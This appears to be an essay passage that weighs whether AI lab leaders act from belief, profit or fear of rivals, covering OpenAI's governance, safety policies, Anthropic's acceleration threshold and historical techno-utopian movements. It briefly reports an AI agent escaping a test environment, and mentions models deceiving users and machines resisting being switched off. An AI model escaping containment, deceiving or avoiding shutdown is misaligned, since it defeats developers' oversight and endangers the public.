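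Treating critics as enemies of progress works differently, because it lowers the estimate of danger. Suppose an executive who will accept a 5 per cent risk puts the danger at 1 per cent, while a critic puts it at 20 per cent. If he gives both estimates equal weight, he gets 10.5 per cent and stops, but if he dismisses the critic as a "doomer", he keeps his own estimate and continues. Ferdinand de Lesseps made a similar mistake at Panama, where he trusted his own judgment over that of engineers, partly because other experts had been wrong about Suez. Critics can make the same mistake if they dismiss every reassuring result as company propaganda.

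### Does optimism make danger look smaller?

People tend to judge benefit and danger together, although the calculations treat them as separate questions. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave university students information about technologies such as nuclear power. Students who read that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower afterwards, even though the text contained no information about risk. Similarly, those who read that the risks were high tended to rate the benefits lower. A hopeful belief may therefore lead people to accept more danger and also to see less of it.

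The experiments tested students, who were not building or selling a technology. But the habit would be especially misleading for AI because, as Jones points out, the systems powerful enough to bring enormous gains are also the most likely to threaten human survival.

AI researchers seem able to be optimistic about superhuman AI while still seeing a risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey cannot show whether optimism had lowered their estimates of that risk.

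## Lab leaders: what they say, what they do, and what drives it

Surveys of researchers reveal little about the few people who decide what the largest AI companies build. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied what those people publish. He listed 19 of them: chief executives and chief technology officers at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, partners in four investment firms, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He then collected their essays, opinion articles and book chapters about the effects of technology on society, limited to pieces of at least 750 words published since 2017. He found 32 and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. The seven were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

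Pérez-Urbina looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He marked sentences that expressed or contradicted this trust, and replies to worries about AI. Central claims, such as the promise of a utopia, counted double. He adjusted the totals for length and subtracted the points against the doctrine from the points for it.

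In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, which count double, and four that put efficiency first, which count once. That makes (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points per 1,000 words. The writer's replies to critics add 2 points and passages against the doctrine subtract 5, so the final score is 5 in favour.

The average text moderately favoured the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme and one-sided. Amodei's November 2023 speech about Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine. His later *Machines of Loving Grace* fell into a group that Pérez-Urbina calls "benign techno-optimism", whose writers hope for near-miracles but also want laws and institutions to steer the technology. Pérez-Urbina warns that this milder version may still protect the industry from harsher critics.

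In ten of the 14 texts, the writer promised something like a utopia and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), for example, Altman reduced human history to the steps that led from melted sand to AI, and predicted that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then answered it in a way that favoured technology, such as by proposing a technical remedy or arguing that the benefits justified the danger. The exception was Andreessen, who acknowledged no risk in his manifesto.

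The result about risk is weaker than it sounds, because some of AI's dangers are technical. An engineer who admits that a model may deceive its users and proposes a better test for deception earns points for the doctrine, but may be right. Amodei's 2023 speech is also among the 13, although it scored strongly against the doctrine overall.

Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text. Pichai argued for regulation in 2020 and by 2025 was warning against rules that hold back innovation. But two texts per person are too few to show a trend, and Pérez-Urbina cautions that people write differently for different audiences. Altman's score rose sharply between July and September 2024, which is a short time for his convictions to change. Pérez-Urbina did not measure whether the texts affected readers or companies, and he urges others to compare the executives' words with their products,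 lobbying and investments.

### What the best-known leaders want

Altman's latest statement is more guarded than his 2024 essay. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should give people more power and leave them in charge of the future. For this reason, they wanted both to keep building AI and to limit how far it may exceed human ability. OpenAI has also declared that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, an unusual aim for a business trying to lead its industry. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and the safeguards, so any explanation of OpenAI based on its beliefs needs to specify whose beliefs it means.

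Amodei gives personal reasons for his hopes. He trained as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. In November 2026 he still considered a halt to AI development impossible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

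Pérez-Urbina found no eligible texts by Demis Hassabis or Musk, who mostly explain themselves in interviews and at product launches. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that AI could bring changes ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times as fast, and lead to "radical abundance". He also said that, given the choice, he would have kept the technology in the lab longer and used it on problems such as cancer.

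Musk wants AI to help people understand the universe, and expects robots to make work optional. He has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. When he presented a new model in July 2025, he said AI would probably turn out well, but that even if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This attitude resembles Marinetti's love of danger, and it gives no weight to people who would rather not take the risk.

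### What researchers and staff believe

Many researchers share the worry. In the 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

They do not necessarily get this worry from the rationalists. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to rationalist writing on AI. The sample was small, but the results suggest that people can fear AI without knowing the movement's arguments.

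In July 2026 many employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI if necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, counted Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

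A petition cannot show what most employees think, because it attracts people who already agree with it. Signing also carried little risk for these people, since their bosses were sympathetic. Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take such shares.

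### Building AI because others will

Lab leaders who fear AI often justify building it by arguing that someone else will build it anyway. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. In 2023 OpenAI said it was working towards superintelligence because it expected the technology to lead to a much better world. It also thought that trying to stop the technology would itself be difficult and risky, because the cost of building it was falling and more people could try. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, two weeks after registering xAI as a company. He later said he had realised that he could be either a spectator or a participant.

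The argument can be sound, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a company working without serious competition would build a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company thinks its own system would carry a 10 per cent risk, and that it has a one in three chance of finishing first. If it joins the race and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to

(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 20) = 16.7 per cent.

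But the newcomer may make the first company hurry. If that raises the first company's risk from 20 to 25 per cent, the total risk is 20 per cent again, and the newcomer's caution has made no difference. If the first company's risk rises further, the newcomer has made the world more dangerous.

Competition makes companies hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a chatbot of their own within ten weeks. The case for a new company joining the race also depends on it being right that it is more careful than the others. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each group thought it would do better than the existing companies, but also increased the competition by starting another one.

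Amodei argues that a careful company can improve the others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading the race also speeds it up. The approach is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety policy, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model.

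The race argument also makes it hard to tell what lab leaders believe from what they do. An optimist builds AI quickly to cure disease, while someone who fears extinction builds it to keep it away from careless people. A nationalist wants to beat China, and an investor who believes none of this expects to sell it at a profit. All four train the next model as soon as they can afford it. We should expect them to act differently from one another only if their rivals agree to stop, or if caution would put them at a disadvantage that their rivals don't share.

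### Where the motives point in different directions

The table shows what three imaginary decision-makers would have done in five real cases. The believer sincerely expects AI to bring either enormous benefits or disaster, and puts a good outcome ahead of the company's survival. The profit-seeker cares only about money. The third runs a company that will accept safety rules as long as no rival gains from them.

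| Decision | Believer | Profit-seeker | Firm afraid of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Keep him out if he cannot be trusted with powerful AI | Bring him back to protect the company's value | Bring him back before staff leave for a competitor |
| OpenAI changes its corporate form, 2024–25 | Keep the charity in control and the limit on profits | Remove both | Remove whatever makes it harder to raise as much money as rivals |
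| Companies revise their safety policies | Keep the safeguards whatever others do | Drop rules that delay sales | Keep the rules only while rivals have similar ones |
| Anthropic meets its AI-acceleration threshold, 2026 | Announce it early and slow down | Announce it if the law requires it or investors will like it | Announce it but hide the details and keep going |
| OpenAI proposes limits on AI's abilities, 2026 | Accept a limit alone if necessary | Support limits that cost competitors more | Accept a limit only if everyone does |

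### OpenAI's board and its shareholders

OpenAI's founders had designed the company so that its mission could override profit. A non-profit board controlled the business and had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees threatened to leave. According to their letter, the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

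A believer could have made that remark about the mission sincerely, and it shows why the board lost. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a strong financial reason to sign the letter. Many may also have thought that Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, or that the board had behaved badly. We can't tell from the letter alone which of these motives led them to sign.

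The crisis is also a poor example of a conflict between safety and profit. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the speed of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, among other things. The crisis shows more clearly that a board with full legal power could not use it against staff who were free to leave for a rich competitor.

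The change of corporate form was more clearly about money. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, because the founders thought AGI might produce almost unlimited wealth. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the business into an ordinary for-profit company that the non-profit would no longer control. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, could withhold billions of dollars if OpenAI failed to restructure in 2025.

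Former employees and others objected to OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware questioned it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on profits and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Removing the limit fits a desire for profit, but it also fits a fear of rivals, because the restructuring gave OpenAI the capital it needed to compete with Google. Belief may have helped to preserve the non-profit's control, but the attorneys general had the legal power to insist on it.

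### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise much.

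Anthropic had included a similar exception in its policy in October 2024, reasoning that it would add little danger by taking a risk that a rival had already taken. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe in time. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make such a promise alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

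Someone seeking profit would have liked these changes, but would not have needed to make them depend on what rivals did. Someone who fears AI could also defend them, because a careful company that falls far behind loses its influence. But each company's safeguards then depend on the least careful company in the race. OpenAI had proposed a different approach in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In late 2026, Anthropic was ahead on several measures, and the two companies were still competing.

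Companies have sometimes lost business by showing restraint. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. The delay gave OpenAI a large head start with customers, which a company driven by profit or fear of rivals would have wanted to avoid. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. These decisions support Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles. The second decision, however, limited how customers could use AI and did not slow its development.

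Voluntary agreements are weaker evidence of motive, because they demand less of the companies that sign them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A believer, a profit-seeker or a worried competitor could have agreed to those terms.

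### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the two conditions for meeting it under the version in force since July 2026. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest steady rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause of the increase.

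On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded the next day that Anthropic had crossed it.

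Anthropic's position changed within days. In early November it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

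A believer would have announced this early, and Anthropic did so before it thought any current model had crossed the line. But it made the announcement in a document for selling shares, and American law punishes companies that hide important facts from investors, so a profit-seeker would also have had good reason to disclose it. Investors might even have welcomed the news. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had told them that its business plan depended on AI that improves AI, and that it would lose to rivals without such AI.

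The access Anthropic gave METR is better evidence of belief, because the company let outsiders examine its research and publish a disagreement with its risk report while it was preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's stated reason, which is that this information could "accelerate other AI developers". Either a fear of a race or a fear of losing one would explain keeping it secret.

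Slowing down would be expensive for Anthropic if its competitors did not. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely control the company for as long as enough of them stay, so they cannot put all the blame on shareholders if it doesn't slow down. He also reads the filing as a promise to admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but to slow development only if the whole industry does.

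### Limits for everyone

In September 2026 Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was speeding up its own research. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the technical problem-solving.

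In late November Pachocki proposed setting common limits based on a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies would agree not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

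Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, but notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is also what a firm afraid of its rivals would argue.

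OpenAI had already made some sacrifices. In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. A profit-seeker might have done the same to avoid lawsuits and another attack on outsiders. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for publishing its perplexity scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

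In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on common measures. He also warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a full system for pacing AI would need to offset them. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, companies teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable system.

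That gap is real whatever Kaplan's motives, and it has commercial consequences. A limit on perplexity would most restrict a company that is strong in the first stage, while a broader limit would restrict whichever company has the best finished models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of such proposals for this reason. Karpf observed that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, but Altman and Musk also responded favourably, and companies that are behind have an interest in slowing the leader. Support for a common limit will be stronger evidence of belief when a company reaches that limit first and has to stop while its rivals catch up.

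## What the cases share, and where AI differs

Rivalry led people to take technological risks long before AI companies raced each other. Some French savers bought Suez shares to spite the English, and Edward Teller promoted digging with nuclear explosives partly because he feared the Soviet Union would offer it first. The table compares the older movements with effective accelerationism. Ferdinand de Lesseps has his own row because he never joined the Saint-Simonians.

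| Case | Belief | Main argument | Politics | Risks, and who bore them | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Simonians | Experts, canals and railways would end poverty and war | Progress is a law of nature | From a church for the poor to Napoleon III | Prison and disease, borne by members | Railway and bank owners, the emperor |
| Lesseps | Canals spread civilisation | He had succeeded at Suez | Friend of rulers, with no programme | Labourers' lives and savers' money | Shipowners and Suez shareholders |
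| Italian Futurists | Speed, machines and war would renew Italy | Struggle is beautiful | Fascism | Their own lives, and those of conscripts and Ethiopians | Mussolini |
| Technocrats | Engineers could end scarcity | The price system must collapse | Refused party politics | Members' time and money | Almost nobody |
| Atomic enthusiasts | Cheap energy and nuclear digging would transform life | Cost forecasts and the Soviet threat | Inside the government | Fallout on people who had not agreed to it | Weapons laboratories, later some electricity users |
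| Internet libertarians | Networks would free people from the state | Knowledge makes central control obsolete | Allies in Congress | Investors' savings and the safety of people attacked online | Users and a few huge companies |
| Effective accelerationists | AI and markets will bring abundance | Growth is good and delay kills | Trump's White House | A possible catastrophe for everyone | So far, AI users, investors and chipmakers |

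### Allies in government

The movements that had the most influence had help from a government. Even the internet libertarians, who hoped to escape the state, needed Congress to protect websites from lawsuits. The Technocrats had no such help and changed almost nothing.

Governments took only the ideas that suited them. Napoleon III had no intention of abolishing inheritance, Mussolini kept the king, and Trump let officials direct industry. A movement's programme is therefore a poor guide to what its allies in government will do.

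Most of the movements also presented their future as inevitable. This encouraged the Saint-Simonians to plan railways across three continents, but it led the Technocrats to wait for a collapse that never came. The Futurists are an exception, since they praised struggle for its own sake.

Strong belief endangered strangers when the believers or their allies had the means to act on it. The Technocrats were as sure of themselves as Teller was, but they harmed almost nobody because they had no money, territory or explosives.

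### Who decided and who paid

In most of the cases, the people who suffered most had little or no say, whether they were conscripts in Egypt and Italy or Utah families who drank contaminated milk after a nuclear test. The Caribbean labourers in Panama had chosen the job, but nobody could have told them how to avoid yellow fever. The Technocrats are the exception, since their members suffered the consequences of their own mistakes.

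The people who made the decisions usually lost less, though some lost a great deal. Two leading Futurists died in the war they had called for. Jules Dingler, the chief engineer at Panama, lost his wife and both his children, and George Gilder lost most of his money in the telecoms crash, which he had not foreseen.

Sharing a danger makes people cautious only if they believe it is real and want to avoid it. The Futurists welcomed the danger to themselves, while Dingler and Gilder underestimated theirs. AI executives would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, but that alone does not ensure they will be careful.

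### Acemoglu and Johnson's theory

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer an explanation for much of this in *Power and Progress* (2023), which uses Lesseps as a leading example. They start from the claim that any technology can develop in several directions. Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, compares this to driving. Enthusiasts and machine-breakers argue over the accelerator and the brake, but both assume that the steering wheel is locked.

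The direction matters because higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use the term "productivity bandwagon" in *Rebalancing AI* for the belief that it does. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a month. The owner buys robots and keeps 50 workers, who still make 1,000 chairs. Output per worker has doubled, but hiring one more person would add hardly any chairs, so the owner has no reason to hire or to pay more. Workers gain if the robots make chairs so cheap that sales rise sharply, or if the new machines create new jobs that only people can do. They lose from what Acemoglu and Johnson call "so-so automation", such as supermarket self-checkouts, which replace cashiers without making food much cheaper.

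In their account, powerful people choose the direction of technology based on their vision of what it is for, and that vision prevails because they can persuade others. People listen to those with money, status and connections, whose success then brings them a bigger audience. Farrell (2024), in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, considers this loop central to the book's argument. The gains from technology spread widely only when other people have "countervailing power", such as unions, elections or independent experts, and can insist on a share.

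*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) takes its main historical evidence from the British textile industry. It notes that cotton became one of the country's largest industries, yet weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. The economist David Ricardo first expected machines to help workers but later changed his mind.

A distinction in Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) helps separate belief from self-interest. A group that gains power usually takes a larger share of what the economy can produce, while a group driven by an ideology may choose technologies that leave society as a whole worse off. Lobbying over the Telecommunications Act of 1996 looks like the first case, since companies won rules that suited them. The French attempt at Panama looks more like the second, because it cost lives and savings and produced no canal. But an honest engineering mistake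 would produce the same result, so waste alone cannot prove that ideology was to blame. Acemoglu concedes that his account of ideology still lacks a formal model and statistical evidence.

### Does "choice" explain anything?

In *Economists Being Economists*, Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, thinks the theory has very little content. He calls it a truism that history could have gone differently, and says this does not show that any particular alternative was realistic. In his view, a country's wage structure emerges from firms, laws, interests and habits that limit what anyone can do, and nobody chooses it. He points out that in the book's own examples, labour was scarce or workers were politically strong when companies adopted technology that helped workers, so the companies had little choice.

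He is right about wages across a whole economy, but some decisions about technology are choices in the ordinary sense. In 1879 the delegates in Paris could have voted for Adolphe Godin de Lépinay's canal with locks, and the Atomic Energy Commission could have stored Utah's milk for eight weeks. In both cases, an expert had proposed a practical alternative to the people in charge. Sarewitz's objection is still a reason to look for the cause in the institutions that let those in charge ignore the expert.

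The economics writer Noah Smith, in his *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, asks for evidence that people can choose technology's direction at all. He found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for workers' benefit. He also disputes the book's history. By one estimate he quotes, British real wages rose by about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose by about 16 per cent. That would mean wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Both accounts could be true, since a national average can rise while weavers get poorer.

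Smith's example of China is a stronger objection to the theory. Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same British machines, and their wages soared. This supports the claim that a machine's effects depend on its surroundings, but wages rose without independent unions or competitive elections. The theory holds only if countervailing power includes workers' ability to leave for a better job, and that would bring it closer to Sarewitz's view that companies raise wages when they have to.

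He also complains that Acemoglu and Johnson treat the Panama Canal as a failure without mentioning that Panama is now much richer than most of its neighbours. But the timing of that prosperity helps their case. The United States controlled the canal until the end of 1999 and handed it over only after decades of Panamanian protest and negotiation. Panama earned much more from the canal once it owned it.

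### Is this an age of blind optimism?

Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that "blind techno-optimism" prevails today. Smith replied that warnings about AI were everywhere, even at San Francisco dance parties, and several other reviewers made similar complaints. In the TLS (2023), the economist Paul Seabright noted that their book presents Bill Gates as an optimist on its first page but later describes him worrying about evil superintelligence. A review on Devpolicy, a development policy blog, cited Elon Musk's warnings and a poll showing that Americans' trust in large technology companies fell sharply between 2018 and 2021. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* accused Acemoglu and Johnson of missing the public's turn against the industry.

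The critics were right about public opinion, and polls since then have strengthened their case. But public doubt may not be enough to check AI development. Most Americans say in these polls that AI is developing too fast, yet companies have continued to speed it up, and they can do so without convincing the public if they have the support of investors and a president.

Smith and Farrell also disagree about whether persuasion is a form of power. Smith objects that if power means whatever gets people their way, the concept explains nothing. Farrell answers that some people can reliably reach a larger and more important audience, and cites a study of American judges by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu. Right-wing foundations had paid for the judges to attend seminars on free-market economics at pleasant resorts. The judges' decisions changed measurably afterwards, and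 the change spread to their colleagues.

*The poverty of anti-tech thought*, Smith's 2026 reply, accepts that rich people may buy influence and use it to become richer still, but says Apple and Amazon succeeded because customers liked their products. The internet's history supports him. Users gained a great deal from search engines and email without forming a union or winning an election, because they could ignore any service they disliked. Countervailing power matters much more where people cannot refuse, as the downwind families in Utah could not. Both situations apply to AI, since anyone can decline to use a chatbot but nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

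Caprettini also points out that a theory in which the powerful persuade everyone else cannot easily explain how ideas from the margins succeed. The Extropians, for example, had almost no money or status when they developed ideas that later reached the founders of AI companies. Rich backers such as Peter Thiel helped those ideas spread but did not invent them.

### The bias in choosing these cases

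People remember a utopian movement when it fails spectacularly or ends in bloodshed. If it succeeds, what it promised becomes part of ordinary life and nobody thinks of it as utopian. The campaigners who wanted clean water in every house, for example, now seem sensible. Any list of famous techno-utopian movements will therefore overrepresent disasters.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly such a list can mislead. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments kept unions weak, and concluded that controlling workers helped a poor country grow. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56 per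 cent of the differences in growth. When she added slow-growing countries from the rest of the world, many of which had also repressed their unions, the figure fell to 7 per cent, and more repression went with very slightly slower growth.

If historians found strong belief in five movements that did harm, they would still need to look for equally strong belief in projects that went well, and for similar harm where nobody had a grand vision, before blaming the belief. Harm without a grand vision is easy to find. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning while making a petrol additive. After a short pause, General Motors and Standard Oil went on selling leaded petrol for decades. They were promising smoother engines, not a new society, so the prospect of profit was enough to keep them selling it.

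*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) warns that selection bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their own cases. A biographer of Lesseps, for example, may blame his faith in progress for the deaths at Panama without checking how many people died on more ordinary tropical projects of the time. Thousands of workers also died building the Panama railway, which an American company built for profit in the 1850s.

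### Gastev and the Soviet science of labour

Aleksei Gastev, a Russian metalworker, trade unionist and poet, wanted people to become more like machines. In 1919 he looked forward to workers so standardised that each could be known by a letter or number instead of a name. The next year he founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow. He based its methods on those of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had used a stopwatch to find the fastest way to do each job. Before the revolution, Lenin had called Taylor's system the enslavement of man by the machine, but he supported Gastev's institute once his government was running factories.

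The institute broke skilled work into simple movements. Trainees learned to use a hammer by holding one that a machine moved for them, until they absorbed the rhythm. By 1938 it had trained about half a million workers, many of them former peasants. But Stalin's government was more interested in output records. From 1935 it celebrated workers who far exceeded their quotas, and used their results to raise quotas for everyone else. Gastev publicly welcomed the campaign. The police arrested him in 1938, and he was shot the following year.

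Gastev's story closely matches the pattern of the earlier cases. He gained influence through a government, which kept the parts of his programme that it wanted, and workers without independent unions could not resist the higher quotas. But his ideas did not cause Stalin's terror, which also killed many people who had no interest in his methods. His case is also a weak test of the pattern, because its bad ending was known in advance and the list of cases already includes too many disasters.

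### Rural electrification in the United States

Rural electrification in the United States is a more informative case because it succeeded. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, compared with more than eight in ten homes in towns. Private companies said that farmers lived too far apart and would use too little power to pay for the lines. Morris Cooke, an engineer who admired Taylor as Gastev did, had argued in the 1920s that cheap electricity would revive the countryside. President Franklin Roosevelt put him in charge of the new Rural Electrification Administration.

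The agency lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives. Farmers paid a small fee to join, and each member had one vote. The agency's engineers simplified the lines, using fewer poles and standard parts, and cut the cost to less than $1,000 a mile. Private companies had often quoted $1,500 or more. This partly answers Smith's challenge, because a government deliberately changed a technology to suit people private companies had not served. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten farms had power.

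In a 2015 study, the economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found that the loans made in the 1930s raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent a fall in the value of farmland. Borrowers repaid nearly all the money. The benefits were uneven, since landlords often saw no reason to wire a tenant's house. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a separate agency that sold power to some of the cooperatives, forced about 15,000 families to leave their homes to make way for its dams and reservoirs.

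Cooke had a grand vision and a powerful ally in government, just as Gastev and the atomic enthusiasts did. Those two features cannot explain why some projects helped people and others hurt them, much as labour repression could not explain growth in Geddes's larger sample. Rural electrification differed from Panama and Plowshare in at least two other ways. Customers could vote on how their cooperative ran the lines, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's theory. Electricity had also worked in cities for fifty years, so the technology was already proven. One success is not enough to tell which difference mattered more, and AI companies currently have neither advantage.

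### A technology that already works

Many of the older promises failed because the technology did not do what its promoters expected, but AI has already produced large results. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next month a model at OpenAI settled a major question about four-dimensional spaces, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs. These results greatly weaken the lesson that utopian promises come to nothing.

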